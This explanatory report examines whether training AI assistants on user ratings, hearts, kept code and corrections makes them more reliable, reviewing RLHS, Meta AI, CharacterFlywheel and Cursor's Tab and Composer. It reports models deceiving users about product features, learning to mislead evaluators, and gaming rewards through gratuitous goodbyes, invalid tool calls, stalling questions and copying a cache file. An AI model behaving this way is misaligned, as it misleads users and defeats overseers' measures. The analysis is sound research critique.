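### Errors that users don't notice

Even if every user rated answers, the ratings would miss errors that users don't recognise. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One judged partly by whether the wording seemed strange. But people often ask an assistant about subjects they don't know, and a wrong answer can be well written. Even experienced users don't always check. One interviewed by Sharma and colleagues looked only at an answer's overall structure and called this "more of a gut check". Interviews probably overstate how well people spot errors, because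 people can't recall errors they never noticed.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ran an experiment in which they knew the truth and the participants didn't. They recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The participants could not see the products' features, so they had to ask a chatbot. They then decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot's service from 1 to 5. Liang and colleagues scored each decision as follows:

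- buying nothing scored 0;
- buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1;
- buying one that did scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

Half the participants used a chatbot trained on judgements made straight after a conversation. Models trained this way sometimes claimed that a product had a feature it lacked. Participants rated this chatbot fairly well, at 3.74 on average, but their decisions averaged −0.16, which was worse than buying nothing. Their ratings had no significant correlation with how good their decisions were. The other half used a more truthful chatbot, trained on judgements that took outcomes into account, and their ratings did correlate with how good their decisions were. The ratings were therefore uninformative for the chatbot that most needed correcting. The setting was extreme because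 participants couldn't look up products, but users who don't check an answer are in much the same position.

*Who's in Charge?* also provides some evidence from real use. It identified rated conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude, typically signaled by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average for all rated conversations. The study doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more accurate answer, and a language model decided which beliefs were false. Still, users would probably have given lower ratings if they had noticed that they were being misled.

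Earlier work found that training can make this problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Approval ratings can also fail to reflect improvements. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, it became more accurate, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, training did not reward good explanations, so the model's explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "unsure".

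Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong, and users notice 200 of the errors. Another 300 answers are right but unwelcome, perhaps because they tell users that a plan won't work. Dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 5% of the time, and satisfied users press thumbs-up 1% of the time.

| Type of answer | Number | User's opinion | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and welcome | 8,700 | Satisfied | 87 thumbs-up |
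| Right but unwelcome | 300 | Dissatisfied | 15 thumbs-down |
| Wrong, and the user notices | 200 | Dissatisfied | 10 thumbs-down |
| Wrong, and the user doesn't notice | 800 | Satisfied | 8 thumbs-up |

Of the 25 thumbs-down, 15 punish correct answers. The 800 unnoticed errors get no thumbs-down at all, and eight of them get a thumbs-up.

Now suppose the company wants fewer thumbs-down. Correcting all 1,000 errors would remove ten, if users welcomed the corrected answers. Replacing the 300 unwelcome answers with pleasant falsehoods that nobody noticed would remove 15, so it would look like the better change by this measure, even though it would raise the number of errors to 1,300.

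### Weighting the ratings

Statisticians have a standard remedy for samples in which some people are more likely to appear than others. In inverse-probability weighting, each rating counts in proportion to how unlikely it was. If a user had a 1% chance of rating an answer, that rating stands for 100 answers. If the chance was 5%, it stands for 20. In symbols, the estimated share of satisfied users is

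$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{rated } i} \frac{f_i}{e_i}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $f_i$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and $e_i$ is the chance that the user would rate answer $i$.

Weighting ratings to correct for uneven response rates works well when the chance of a rating depends on something the company can see, such as the topic. Suppose an assistant gives 5,000 answers about coding and writes 5,000 poems. Users rate 2% of the coding answers, and 60 of those 100 ratings are positive. They rate 0.5% of the poems, and 20 of those 25 ratings are positive. The raw share of positive ratings is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Each coding rating stands for 50 answers and each poem rating for 200, so the weighted share is (60 × 50 + 20 × 200) ÷ 10,000, or 70%. This is the correct average of 60% for coding and 80% for poems, as long as satisfied and dissatisfied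 users within each topic are equally likely to rate.

If they aren't, the method fails. In the earlier example, dissatisfied users were five times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. Only 95 of the 120 ratings, or 79%, were thumbs-up, although 95% of users were satisfied. A company that knew each group's chance of rating could weight each thumbs-up by 100 and each thumbs-down by 20, and get the right figure. But the company only sees that users rated 120 of the 10,000 answers, or 1.2%. If it uses that chance for everyone, all the ratings get the same weight and the estimate stays at 79%.

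More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. Let $q$ be the share of satisfied users, $r_+$ the chance that a satisfied user rates and $r_-$ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. Then

$$\text{thumbs-up per answer} = q\,r_+ \qquad \text{thumbs-down per answer} = (1-q)\,r_-$$

A company can count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but those two counts can't determine three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Suppose 95% of 10,000 users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The company gets 95 thumbs-up and 25 thumbs-down. It would get about the same counts if 79% of users were satisfied and 1.2% of each group left a rating. The company can only tell which is true with information from outside the ratings.

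Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how much outside information would help correct this bias. They cite a live system whose ratings suggested that 34% of answers were satisfactory, while a corrected estimate was 83%. For their own test, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. They treated those scores as the truth and simulated users whose likelihood of rating an answer depended on its topic and their opinion of it. Their method automatically sorts conversations into topics, estimates the share of satisfactory answers in each, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations.

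The simple average of the simulated ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the bias. Versions of the method with only vague assumptions about who rates did little better, with errors of 22 to 33 points. When Morandi and Viswanathan added rough estimates of how often people press thumbs-up and how much more readily they press thumbs-down, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

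The researchers seem too optimistic in believing that any company can read these two figures off its own feedback system. A log shows how many thumbs-down arrive for each thumbs-up, but this ratio depends both on how many users are dissatisfied and on how readily they rate, which is the original problem. A company could get better estimates by surveying a random sample of users and getting nearly all of them to answer. The researchers set the bias themselves in the simulation, so it doesn't show how well a company would do with a poor guess.

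Even a perfect correction would not make the ratings a measure of reliability. Morandi and Viswanathan define a good answer as one that a person would rate satisfactory. In the invented example, the right weights raise the figure from 79% to 95%, the true share of satisfied users, but only 90% of the answers were correct. The corrected figure is higher because it counts the 800 unnoticed errors as successes.

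### Ratings that come too early

Users sometimes discover an error only after they have acted on it. A person who asks for help with a tax return may give the answer a thumbs-up, then have the return rejected by the tax office months later. By then the rating may already be in a training set. ChatGPT users couldn't change a rating once they had submitted it, according to *Constraining Participation*.

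Liang and colleagues measured the effect of this delay in their shopping experiment. After the first rating, they told buyers whether the product met the requirement and asked everyone to rate the chatbot again. They also asked buyers whether they would keep the product or return it, and used the answers to calculate a regret rate.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Average decision score | Regret rate |
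|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed about equally good from their first ratings alone, but their second ratings were more than a point apart.

Real ratings seem to change with hindsight too. In *Who's in Charge?*, some users had sent a message Claude drafted, for instance to a former partner, and came back to say they regretted it. Among rated conversations, those with signs that the user had acted against their own values got a thumbs-up much less often than average, and many of those signs were expressions of regret. But someone who regrets following an assistant's advice may never return to that conversation.

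Asking users for a rating later, once they know how things turned out, would help with advice that succeeds or fails within days, such as a repair or a recipe. But it brings back the problem of selection, because people whose plans went badly wrong may be more willing to answer, or may have stopped using the product. Later ratings are also too slow for Cursor's five-hour update cycle, which leaves no time to learn whether code causes trouble a month later. And some users never find out that they were wrong. *Who's in Charge?* identified users who had acted on a false belief, and most of them still held it when the conversation ended, so a later survey might well have produced another thumbs-up.

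Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome instead. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen next. A judge sees this outcome before rating the assistant. The reasoning behind the method can be put in two formulas, here slightly simplified. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit to a user who acts on $z$ when the world is in state $s$. An immediate rating reflects

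$$V_{\text{now}} = \text{average of } U(s,z) \text{ over } s \sim b(s|z)$$

where $b(s|z)$ is what the user believes about the world after the conversation. A rating after a simulated outcome reflects

$$V_{\text{later}} = \text{average of } U(s,z) \text{ over } s \sim P(s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the simulator's view of the world, which it forms without seeing the conversation.

The assistant's answer changes $z$. In the first formula, this affects both what the user does and what the user expects to happen, so a false promise can raise the rating. In the second, it affects only what the user does. Suppose a chatbot convinces a customer that a television without 8K resolution is 90% likely to have it. If a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer and one without it is worth −1, the customer expects a benefit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A simulator with access to the television's actual features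 gives −1. Training on the customer's estimate therefore rewards the lie, whereas using the simulator's value penalizes it.

To test this, Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged the conversations. When it judged shopping conversations immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose steadily during training while the benefit to the simulated customer fell below zero. When it judged them after seeing an outcome, both rose. Training on shopping conversations alone also affected results on other subjects. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training with immediate judgements and 0.50 with delayed judgements.

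The human experiment supports these results, since people made better decisions with the chatbot trained on hindsight. But it was an easy case for the method, because each product either met the requirement or didn't, and a table listed the true features. Nothing comparable exists for most legal or medical questions, or for advice about a marriage. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

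They also argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because the assistant cannot influence its errors and so gains nothing by misleading the user about them. This argument addresses deception better than ignorance. If the simulator makes the same mistake about tax law as the assistant, it will predict that the tax office will accept the return, and training will reward the wrong advice.

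## What happened when companies trained live products on user reactions?

Meta and Cursor have published results from products they changed in response to user reactions. Meta trained its general chatbot, Meta AI, to earn heart reactions, and used thumbs-up more cautiously for its social chat characters. Cursor trained two coding models on whether programmers accepted or kept the code. Most releases improved the behaviour the company was measuring. There is much less evidence that the answers became more correct, and the clearest gains in correctness came from other kinds of training.

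### Hearts on Meta AI

Han and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback, or RLUF. In an A/B test, they compared the three versions of the chatbot trained with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
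| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score for predicted hearts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on a test set | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise was an increase from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to about 1,280. More than 99.8% of each version's answers got no heart, so the test provides very little information about what users thought of those answers.

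The larger gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 187 to 374 extra hearts per million, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the 0.1 version was 7 to 187, so its low end was barely above zero. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and leave many hearts. The true intervals are therefore probably wider, and the smaller gain is less certain than it looks.

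The test also shows how well the user-signal model predicts hearts for a chatbot trained to score well on it, which the model's earlier 0.95 correlation with live results could not show. For the two heart-trained versions, the predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, but within the margin of error. At these weights, the score still had some use for predicting hearts after training.

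Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model gives Bradley-Terry scores, where only the gaps between scores matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator would be expected to prefer the better of two answers 52% of the time if their scores differed by 0.07, the gap between the first two versions, and 56% of the time if they differed by 0.25, as with the 0.3 version. This loss is modest, but it is an average over all the test prompts, while the extra hearts went to about three answers in 10,000.

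Han and colleagues write in their paper's introduction that the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their results for the 0.3 version don't fit that claim. They thought the 0.1 version had the better balance.

The 0.3 version also began saying goodbye for no reason. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. When one user greeted the chatbot, a heart-trained version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish and got a farewell, then another after each further message. Both heart-trained versions ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

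This is reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. But the goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in hearts. The 0.3 version included "bye" in about 2% more of its answers. If those extra answers received hearts at twice the average rate, or 0.2% instead of 0.1%, they would add about 21 hearts per million answers, out of the 280 gained.

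Most of the gain probably came from a change in tone. Han and colleagues found that the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A warmer tone may be part of what users wanted there, so it isn't obviously a hack, but it doesn't help someone who needs the right figure for a tax return. Removing the goodbyes would have fixed the most visible fault but left most of the training's effect in place.

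Han and colleagues did not publish a measure of factual accuracy for the three versions. Their user-signal model was weak on facts, so there is little reason to expect that accuracy improved. The helpfulness score, which is based on annotators' judgements, is the closest thing to a measure of reliability, and it fell. They also did not report whether users of the heart-trained versions came back more often, although they chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to returning users. They suspected that the hacking might please users in the short term but reduce longer-term use.

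### Engagement with Meta's characters

For its social characters, Meta measured engagement rather than hearts. Nie and colleagues describe fifteen versions of the model, which they call CharacterFlywheel. They built seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight afterwards. They had two measures of engagement:

- breadth is the share of days in the test on which a user engaged at all, averaged over all the users in the group;
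- depth is the average amount of engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engaged at least once.

The table gives the change in each measure compared with the model then in use. "Unclear" means the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The last two columns are win rates: how often a reward model rated the new version's answer above the old one's, first on internal conversations and then on users' conversations. A win rate of 50% means the two versions tied.

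| Version and release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, August 2024 | −0.4% (unclear) | +3.5% (unclear) | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9, September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% (unclear) | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10, September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11, October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12, November 2024 | +0.1% (unclear) | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
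| 13, January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14, February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15, March 2025 | +0.4% (unclear) | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight releases increased engagement. That is true of depth if we count version 8's gain, which was unclear. Six releases clearly improved at least one measure, and four clearly improved both.

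Users' reactions account for little of the improvement, since they only helped to rank candidate answers for training. Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and this alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about equal to that release's entire gain. Version 10 also offered pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues considered the main reason for its further gain.

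Live use helped more clearly by supplying prompts written to the current model, whether or not people had rated its answers. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

Version 12 was the failure, because the people who used it engaged less. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its answers above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate of any release, but on internal conversations its win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of answers that the reward model could not score reliably. They adopted a rule to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%.

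The reasoning behind the rule is sound, but the 65% limit is based on a single failure. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on users' conversations and were among the most successful releases. (Nie and colleagues state that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but their own figure for version 14 is 68.1%.) Nie and colleagues also treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning sign, and on this evidence it is more useful than the limit. The gap was 27 points for version 12, the one that failed, and no more than 11 for any other release. Still, eight releases with one clear failure are too few to test either rule properly.

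The reward models also went out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on recorded conversations from its most recent batch of data, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches, which ran to the end of December. On annotators' own chats with the characters, its accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, about the same as chance. Adding new data fixed this each time. A company that keeps training against an old reward model may therefore be optimizing for a score that has little to do with what people now prefer.

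Nie and colleagues decided against using the thumbs-up model as a direct reward, partly because of version 12 and partly because they had found four biases in such models. Three involved clarifying questions, kinds of conversation and the user's earlier mood. The fourth involved endings. Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the model learns to score pleasantries and flattery highly. Nie and colleagues connect this with the flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Meta AI learned to say goodbye through much the same effect.

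Some bad habits come from the training conversations rather than the reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. Nie and colleagues therefore began to clean up the training prompts as well as the reward.

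Tuning the characters at first lowered their scores on standard tests. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from. It also scored lower on a set of short programming tasks (66.6%, compared with 86.0%) and a broad test of knowledge (79.5%, compared with 83.6%). These losses came before the public launch, so public ratings did not cause them. Between versions 8 and 14, the mathematics score rose from 55.4% to 58.7% and the knowledge score from 83.2% to 84.5%, while the programming score fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. It is hard to tell how the feedback affected these scores, because Meta was also mixing in Llama's original training data to protect these abilities.

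The characters did become more reliable, in the sense of doing what the user asked. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, marked 26.6% of version 2's answers as breaking the character's instructions, but only 5.8% of version 8's. Wrongful refusals on internal conversations fell from 19.6% in version 1 to 14.6% in version 15. Nie and colleagues credit the improvement in following instructions to their annotators, who marked violations and rewrote the answers. Most of that improvement happened before the public could use the characters.

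### Suggestions in Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor that was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change to the code and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has many accepted and rejected suggestions to learn from.

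A wrong suggestion is a distraction, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a simple reward can teach this. The model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making the suggestion is

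$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by making suggestions above that threshold and none below it. The company can change the threshold by changing the rewards. For example, rewards of 0.9 for acceptance and −0.1 for rejection would set it at 10%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and also depends on the length of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

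GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, had used a separate filter for the same purpose. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the model that makes the suggestions to produce fewer bad ones. The training method works properly only on suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor had to keep releasing new versions to users. Releasing each version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

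The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but rejected fewer. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new model would make 79 and they would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

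This is a real improvement, because dropping suggestions at random would have left the acceptance rate unchanged. Tab learned to tell which suggestions programmers would reject, but it doesn't seem to have found many more good ones. Programmers also judge suggestions quickly, and may accept one that is nearly right because correcting it takes less time than typing the whole thing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain gave no figures for errors in the accepted code, so their results show that Tab became less distracting but not that its code had fewer bugs.

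### Composer and its two loopholes

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to written requests. In each five-hour cycle, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues collect billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, turn the users' reactions into rewards, and adjust the model. They then test it on benchmarks including CursorBench, whose tasks come from the company's own engineers. If its performance hasn't seriously declined, users get the new version.

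Jackson and colleagues published three A/B test results for Cursor's Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the time users spent waiting fell by 10.3%. The first two results suggest that the agent's work improved. But Cursor published no margins of error, numbers of users or starting rates, so it's hard to judge how meaningful such small changes are.

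Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. In one, it made invalid tool calls (faulty requests to do things like read a file or run a command) on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor discarded examples with invalid calls. The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward values, but if a good result earned 0.75, a bad one −0.25 and a discarded example 0, the model would do better by making an invalid call whenever its chance of success was below 25%. Cursor had deliberately let Tab do nothing for a reward of 0, but it gave Composer an equivalent option by accident. It fixed the fault by counting invalid calls as failures.

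The other loophole was harder to spot because it involved clarifying questions, which Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Nothing in this reward discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits began to drop steeply. Staff noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

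At Meta, by contrast, the chatbots trained on the heart reward asked half as many questions. Neither company had intended to change how often its model asked for clarification. In both cases, the number of questions depended on a detail of the reward, not on how often users' requests were unclear.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to hide, because real users are trying to get something done and will notice. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is a very big assumption. Both loopholes existed because the reward did not capture what users wanted, and it was Cursor's staff who found the second one, by looking at a rate that the reward didn't include.

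Training without live users has loopholes too. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model started to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments and at times used only the terminal, ignoring its other tools. Composer 2.5 trained partly on tasks in which it had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, in one case it recovered the missing part from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. The special danger of live training is that users may receive the faulty version before anyone notices the fault.

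Composer became much better at writing correct code. Its CursorBench score rose from 38.0% for Composer 1 to 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2. But the technical report attributes Composer 2's improvement to further training on code and to reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, with rewards for correct and concise work. Composer 2 also started from another company's open model, Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0% on the same test. The A/B results for user reactions are separate and much smaller evidence.

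Cursor's later announcements don't show how much user reactions improve its models. Cursor attributes the gains in Composer 2.5 to harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and a technique that inserts a written hint at the point where the model went wrong. Cursor calls this technique "textual feedback", but the feedback doesn't come from users. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers work with agents. But Cursor describes the model's reinforcement learning as practice on difficult problems in realistic environments. No published test compares either model with a copy trained without the user data.

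### Kept code and hearts

Cursor's measures still have an advantage over Meta's, because code has to work. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two ways Cursor judges its agent from live use. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code still in the user's files after fixed periods. The other uses a language model to read the user's next message. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to the next feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in a stack trace (the error message from a crashed program).

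A user can give a heart in a second and faces no consequences if the answer turns out to be wrong. A programmer who keeps faulty code may face a failed test, a crash or a colleague's objection, any of which is a reason to remove it. The stack trace is even better evidence, because it comes from running the code and doesn't depend on whether the user liked the agent's manner.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits, of which 800 are correct. A week later, programmers have kept 90% of the correct edits and 50% of the wrong ones.

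| | Correct | Wrong | Share that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Kept | 720 | 100 | 88% |
| Removed | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Now suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, again 80% correct, and users leave hearts on 0.10% of the correct answers and 0.09% of the wrong ones. The correct answers get 800 hearts and the wrong ones 180, so 82% of the answers with a heart are correct, barely more than the 80% for all answers. A missing heart is no more useful, because nearly every answer lacks one. In contrast, a user removing an edit is strong evidence of a problem, and Cursor can detect it.

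The advantage shrinks when programmers keep code they haven't read. A security flaw, for instance, can stay in a program for years without causing a crash.

An agent can also raise its Keep Rate by attempting less. If it makes only small, safe edits and asks a question about everything else, programmers will keep nearly all of its code. The clarifying-question loophole was leading to roughly this behavior. For Tab, Cursor published both the drop in suggestions and the rise in acceptance rate, so readers can calculate that the number of accepted suggestions stayed level. For Composer 1.5, it published the rise in edits kept but not the number of edits attempted or tasks finished. Some of the 2.28% rise could therefore reflect more caution rather than better code.

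Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect longer waits as agents take on longer jobs and users check on them every few hours or less often. There would be fewer reactions to learn from, but each would be a judgement on a finished piece of work.

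## Does learning from users' corrections make answers more reliable?

Unlike a thumbs-down, a reply such as "No, the deadline is in April" shows the company what was wrong with an answer and, if the user is right, how to fix it. A model that sees the reply can usually correct that answer. It is harder to show that training on many such replies makes later answers to other people more reliable. In the best published tests, models became somewhat better at doing what users asked, but hardly more accurate on questions of fact.

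Training on conversations can improve a model even if the feedback in them is worthless, because the model also learns from the conversations themselves. To tell whether the feedback helps, researchers have to compare the model with one trained on similar conversations without the feedback. An early study of machine translation shows how much this comparison matters.

### Two early attempts

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied how eBay shoppers rated the site's Spanish translations of English product titles, on a scale of one to five stars. They collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of the titles, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). One title, for a mix of bean seeds, averaged 1 star from shoppers and 4.66 from annotators.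 The shoppers may have been rating the product, the picture or the whole purchase. The annotators also agreed poorly with one another, so product titles may be hard to rate.

Kreutzer and colleagues first used the star ratings directly as a reward. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The model scored 28.4 before training and 28.2 after. When they assigned the ratings to titles at random, the trained model again scored 28.2.

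The researchers then trained the model to imitate only the translations with five stars, and the score rose to 34.4. Training on the same number of randomly selected translations gave 34.2, so the model had benefited from seeing eBay titles, however their translations were rated.

Shoppers' searches were more useful. When someone typed a query in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the model for using words from the query. One shopper had searched for "candado" (a lock), but the translated title said "cerradura", another word for lock. With this reward, a score for how well titles matched queries rose to 68, compared with 63 for a model trained on the same titles without it, while BLEU hardly changed. The model had learned to use shoppers' words, a real but narrow improvement for a search page.

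In 2022 Meta put a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online partly to collect conversations and feedback from the public. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to retrain it in large batches, and says the training must withstand users who deliberately mislead the model. The next version, BlenderBot 3x, learned from the public data and did better than BlenderBot 3 in human evaluations, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), although both had problems in conversation. BlenderBot 3x's developers also expected feedback to become harder to give as models overtook the average person in more subjects.

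### Five kinds of reply

BlenderBot's developers had invited feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that users gave without being asked. One of them read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations.

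| Kind of reply | Example | Number found | What training could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | If the next answer is better, the two answers form a pair |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 | The correction itself |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 | Only the fact that the answer was bad |
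| Asks for something the answer should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 | The missing detail; the rest may have been fine |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 | An answer to imitate |

Only 18 of the 101 replies told the model what it had got wrong and how to put it right. Praise was rarer still.

Reading a million conversations by hand would take too long, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral, to look for the five kinds of reply. In the conversations the researcher had read, Mixtral identified 134 pieces of feedback, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 others. Some of its mistakes were debatable. For example, one user asked how the model worked and then whether it could run on a home computer. The second question could be a complaint about a missing detail or just a new question. In the full collection, Mixtral found about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with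 about 15 complaints for every piece of praise.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took three small models that had only learned to predict text and trained them on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the largest, Mistral-7B, to those of the version without this training 78% of the time. But when the researchers trained another copy on the same number of randomly chosen chat examples, GPT-4 preferred its answers 75% of the time. With two other automatic judges, the model trained on praised answers led the one trained on random examples by four to six points. As with the eBay titles, most of the benefit came from training on examples at all, rather than from users' feedback. Adding users' complaints to the training, through the KTO method, raised GPT-4's figure from 78% to 79%.

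### What users complain about and praise

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* labelled every message after the first in 74 conversations from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

Users who quickly got what they wanted had already left, so this doesn't mean that nearly all users end up dissatisfied. The study also defines complaints broadly enough to include many requests for changes to an essay.

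Praise has a different problem, because training on every praised answer would teach a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The researchers used an automatic tool to score how toxic users' requests were, and found slightly higher scores for requests that led to praise than for randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Some LMSYS users were trying to jailbreak the model, or trick it into breaking its safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to go further.

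In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise were on average the clearest and most demanding, so users may have been praising good work. Refusals explain few of the complaints, since models refused fewer than 3% of requests in either collection.

### Rewriting the answers that users complained about

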